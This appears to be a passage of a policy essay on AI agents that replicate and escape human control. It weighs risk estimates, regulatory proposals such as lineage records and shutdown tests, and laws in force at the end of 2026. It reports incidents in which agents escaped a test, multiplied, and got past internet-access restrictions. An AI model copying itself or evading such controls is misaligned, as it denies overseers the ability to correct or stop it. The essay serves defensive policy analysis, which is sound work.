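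A member of Parliament asked in February whether the next edition would include loss of control. Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* by pointing to the science department's separate AI risk register, which includes such scenarios, but he gave no likelihood for them. The House of Lords Library also leaves their likelihood and impact uncertain.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, gives no number for the likelihood of loss of control either. According to the report, some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. The report lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" among seven capabilities that could contribute to it. It also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI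 systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily to take control back.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk that humans would lose control of them. Their chart of replication abilities used two models that were already old, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They also wrote that agents reliably failed at longer tasks. That claim looks out of date after the July attack, which lasted for days, although the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers.

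Placing the danger on the British chart of likelihood and impact would require an estimate of its probability, which would depend partly on whether it was classed as a threat or a risk. The government assesses threats, which are malicious, over two years because they change quickly, and other risks over five. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. If we take 10 per cent as the minimum and assume the same risk each year, the chance is about 2 per cent over two years and just over 5 per cent over five. The two-year figure is in the middle of the register's five bands (1 to 5 per cent), and the five-year figure is in the next band up (5 to 25 per cent), alongside a new pandemic. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent by 2100 comes to about 0.02 per cent over five years, which is in the lowest band.

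Planners can act without resolving this disagreement about extinction. The register uses "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, which leave out highly unlikely extremes. Officials could plan for an AI lineage that disrupts hospitals and payments for three months, much as they plan for a long power cut, and the plan would be useful whichever forecasters are right.

### Four routes without a war

In a laboratory accident, AI agents escape from a test or a bacterium escapes from a flask. The laboratory should be the first to notice, but Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did. Responsibility is fairly clear because one organisation ran the test, but the state may have difficulty finding out that an accident has happened. CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, from September 2026, reports that no general American rule requires AI developers to disclose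 dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must report a cyber incident within four business days if they decide it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people about certain leaks of personal data. An agent that copied itself during a test and hurt nobody might trigger neither rule. Federally funded biologists must report work that may lead to a mirror organism within 24 hours. If an escaped agent committed a crime, the Justice Department could argue that its developer had recklessly or knowingly allowed the crime.

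Open release makes responsibility harder to establish. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, a hobbyist removes its safeguards, a second person connects it to the internet, and it starts to spread. The victims and the companies that rent out servers would probably notice first, and nobody would have a full record of what the model had done. Each person involved could blame the others. *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV, reports that under new Italian rules courts will presume that an AI system caused a victim's harm unless the company proves otherwise. The presumption helps someone suing a known company, but not someone harmed by an anonymous hobbyist's version. Police can seize servers and governments can order websites to remove the file, but neither can retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded.

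Commercial competition may produce no incident, since agents that multiply by renting more computers may all be serving satisfied customers. An insurer or regulator that compared many companies might see the pattern, but no single company would be responsible for it. The state's best tool is a rule that binds all competitors equally, such as a limit on how much computing an agent may rent without a person's approval. Companies could agree on a limit themselves, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addressed this problem after Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. A government limit would largely avoid the antitrust problem.

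Slow dependence, the passive kind of loss of control, is the hardest kind to notice because it has no clear starting point. A government would have to look for it, for instance by measuring how many hospitals and banks could work for a week without their AI systems. It can develop without anyone breaking a law, since each decision to hand over a task can be reasonable. States could respond with their ordinary powers over taxes, employment and public contracts, and could require essential services to practise working by hand. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers AI alongside reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies, so it is a sensible place to include slow dependence.

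*Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, argues that governments should regulate the companies and states that hand over decisions, not only the AI systems that receive them. It also recommends studying when to move people out of particular oversight roles and warns against "unnecessary guardrails". These recommendations are hard to combine because a society that removes all its supervisors has become dependent on AI, even though any one of them may be unnecessary.

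### Can anyone control all copying?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the most ambitious proposal. Their main recommendation, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes it, is centralised human control over AI reproduction, which must be "absolute and complete". They also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage.

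A workable system of complete control would set different rules for different kinds of reproduction. An agent might be free to start helpers on its owner's account, up to a fixed number, but copying the weights to somebody else's computer or training a successor would require a licence. Companies start new instances of their models constantly, so requiring official approval for each one would halt the industry.

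Open-weight models are the hardest to control. A government could forbid new releases, but people around the world already have copies of the old ones, so it would have to control the computers that run them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, and running it at a useful speed usually takes several data-centre chips. Governments could require the owners of such chips to check their customers' identities, as banks do. But a model with 8 billion weights takes up only 4 gigabytes at the same precision and can run on a laptop. Rules for data centres would therefore miss small models, and this gap would matter more if developers kept fitting more ability into them.

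Control over open-weight models will therefore be incomplete. It would favour the models that escape it, but restrictions on large computers could still help defenders by slowing how fast those models multiply. "Absolute and complete" control is a poor standard because no government can achieve it, and a government that tried might neglect cheaper measures that would be good enough.

Central control also requires a regulator with authority over all the leading developers. An American licensing office would have no authority over Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open-weight models. An international agency would have that authority only if rival governments let its inspectors into their data centres.

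### Testing an ordinary coding agent

Rana and Singh propose a more modest measure, an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model. They argue that existing rules are based on a model's abilities and intended use, and so can miss the point at which a program becomes a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. They cite a 2026 experiment called Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrote its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run.

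They would check for five properties. For example, they might check an agent that fixes bugs for a software company. The agent can start helper agents, keeps notes from one job to the next, and writes small tools for itself. Every month, the company keeps the settings under which the agent fixed the most bugs.

| Property | How the coding agent has it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or starting new instances | It starts helpers that stop when the job ends | The company, which sets a maximum number |
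| Traits that persist | Its notes and tools carry over to later jobs | The company, which can erase them |
| Ways to vary | It rewrites its notes and tools | Mostly the agent |
| Selection | The settings that fix the most bugs stay in use | The company, which chooses the score |
| Access to the outside world | It runs commands and downloads software inside a sealed environment | The company, as long as the seal holds |

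The agent has all five properties, at least weakly, but checking only whether each is present would flag almost every coding agent on the market. The last column is more informative. If the company gave the agent a payment card and let it rent servers and install itself on them, the answer would change in four of the five rows. The company would no longer set the number of copies, it couldn't erase notes on servers it didn't know about, and copies that earned enough to pay for their servers would outlast those that only fixed bugs.

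Rana and Singh would forbid that permission. Their conditions for release rule out agents that acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. They also require isolated environments, independent logs of risky actions, and planned shutdown tests, and developers must sign each variant and be able to revoke it. The original coding agent would meet the first two conditions but probably fail the signing requirement, because its notes change with every job and nobody signs the new version.

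These rules are useful, but Rana and Singh asked for measurable thresholds and mostly offer prohibitions instead. They don't explain how much memory is too much or how to turn five answers into one decision. Lewontin's conditions suggest a partial answer, because a developer can prevent natural selection by reliably removing any one of the three. Erasing the notes after each job would remove most of the heredity, although the agent would repeat its mistakes. Some heredity would return if the company trained its next model on records of the agent's work.

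Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of changes to an agent's instructions, memory, tools and weights. Suppose each version of an agent produces three new ones, so that after six rounds there have been 1,093 versions, including the original. If a tester traced a dangerous behavior to one version from the second round, the company could use the records to withdraw that version and its 120 descendants and leave the other 972 running. Without records, it would have to test or withdraw all 1,093. Records would do little about an escaped agent or a model that strangers had merged from several others, because they help only if somebody keeps them.

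### Acting without proof

Müller and colleagues justify immediate regulation by the precautionary principle. They quote the version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under that version, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent it. Müller and colleagues go further, arguing that because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

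The Rio version of the precautionary principle removes one excuse for delay but still requires that a measure be worth its cost. Müller and colleagues' version has no such requirement, and it lets the most pessimistic expert set the policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid every course of action, including the precautions, because each carries some risk. In the case of AI, some experts fear an uncontrollable lineage, while others fear a government that uses its control of computing to stay in power for ever. A rule based only on the worst outcome would both require central control of AI and forbid it.

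A version that takes costs into account avoids this contradiction. A measure is worth taking if the harm, multiplied by the reduction in its probability, is greater than the cost. Suppose an escape that got out of hand would do $10 trillion of damage. A rule about lineage records that cost $1 billion a year would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly probability by more than 0.01 percentage points. A one-year halt to AI development that cost $1 trillion would have to reduce the probability by more than 10 percentage points. These figures are invented. Placing a higher value on human survival would lower both thresholds, but the halt would still have to reduce the probability by a thousand times as much as the rule. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can therefore support record-keeping and shutdown tests while opposing a halt.

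Acting on a false alarm can do harm. In 1976, after a new strain of influenza killed an American soldier, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. A few hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the programme. If uncontrolled AI evolution is still a long way off, as Boudry argues in Quillette, strict controls now would delay useful products for years and might make people less willing to listen to a later, better-founded warning. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

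Central control would carry a further danger, because an office that licensed all large-scale copying of AI would decide who could use a very powerful technology. Large companies could afford the lawyers and small ones might not, and a government could refuse licences to its critics. If officials treated the subject as a national security matter, they might also keep their reasons secret. Laws that expire unless the legislature renews them and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce this danger. Lineage records and limits on what agents may rent need much less central power.

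### The rules at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing replication. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Its preamble lists models that make copies of themselves among the risks to consider, and the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model. But these duties apply to a model and its developer, so they fit poorly if the model stays the same while the notes and tools around it evolve. Rana and Singh make this criticism of existing frameworks.

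The United States has no comparable federal law. California's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue have further duties, and CNA reports that these include disclosing how they assess the risk of their technology escaping human control. That would cover an agent that copied itself and escaped human control, but not self-copying alone. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest of these companies. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. The Trump administration wants to override state laws that conflict with its policy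 of light regulation, but they remain in force unless a court decides otherwise. California officials nevertheless proposed further legislation in November, including ways for the state to respond to AI emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

Members of Congress have proposed several bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. A shutdown mechanism works only on computers the developer can reach, so it would do little about copies elsewhere. The Stop Rogue AI Act is more relevant to replication because it would produce guidelines for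 tracking agents and verifying who built them. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax", which makes strong federal legislation less likely.

Inshe TV reports that Anthropic has proposed a bill under which a court could stop a model that threatened to kill more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. A court order might come too late to stop a growing population of agents. If the agents did $1 million of damage in their first week and twice as much each week after that, the weekly damage would pass a billion dollars in the eleventh week. A judge who waited until then would face about a thousand times as many agents as at the start. It would be better if the judge could act on a forecast, but that would require evidence of how fast the agents were multiplying.

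A British bill would ban "artificial superintelligence", which it defines by its ability to seriously damage national security by evading or disabling the authorities. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill would also restrict the resources needed to build such a system. This definition doesn't require a hostile actor, so it suits an accidental escape. But it refers to a single system, and a million weak agents might together do serious damage that none could do alone. The bill lacked government support and was unlikely to become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government had also rejected an emergency "kill switch".

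In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to independent checks on their most powerful models. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could test whether a model can copy itself, but the published accounts of the accord don't mention a requirement to do so.

The laboratories' own pauses have had a more direct effect on reproduction. In September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. While such a pause lasts, it prevents new successors and stops existing models from running as agents. But OpenAI decides when to end the pause, which doesn't affect other companies' models or weights that people have already downloaded.

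After a summit the same month, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help prevent an accident from becoming a war, though it doesn't restrict replication. If agents that had escaped from an American company began shutting down Chinese power stations, Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack. American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened and share what they knew about stopping the agents. This would work only if the company recognised its own agents in time. In July, OpenAI took about a week to recognise its own.
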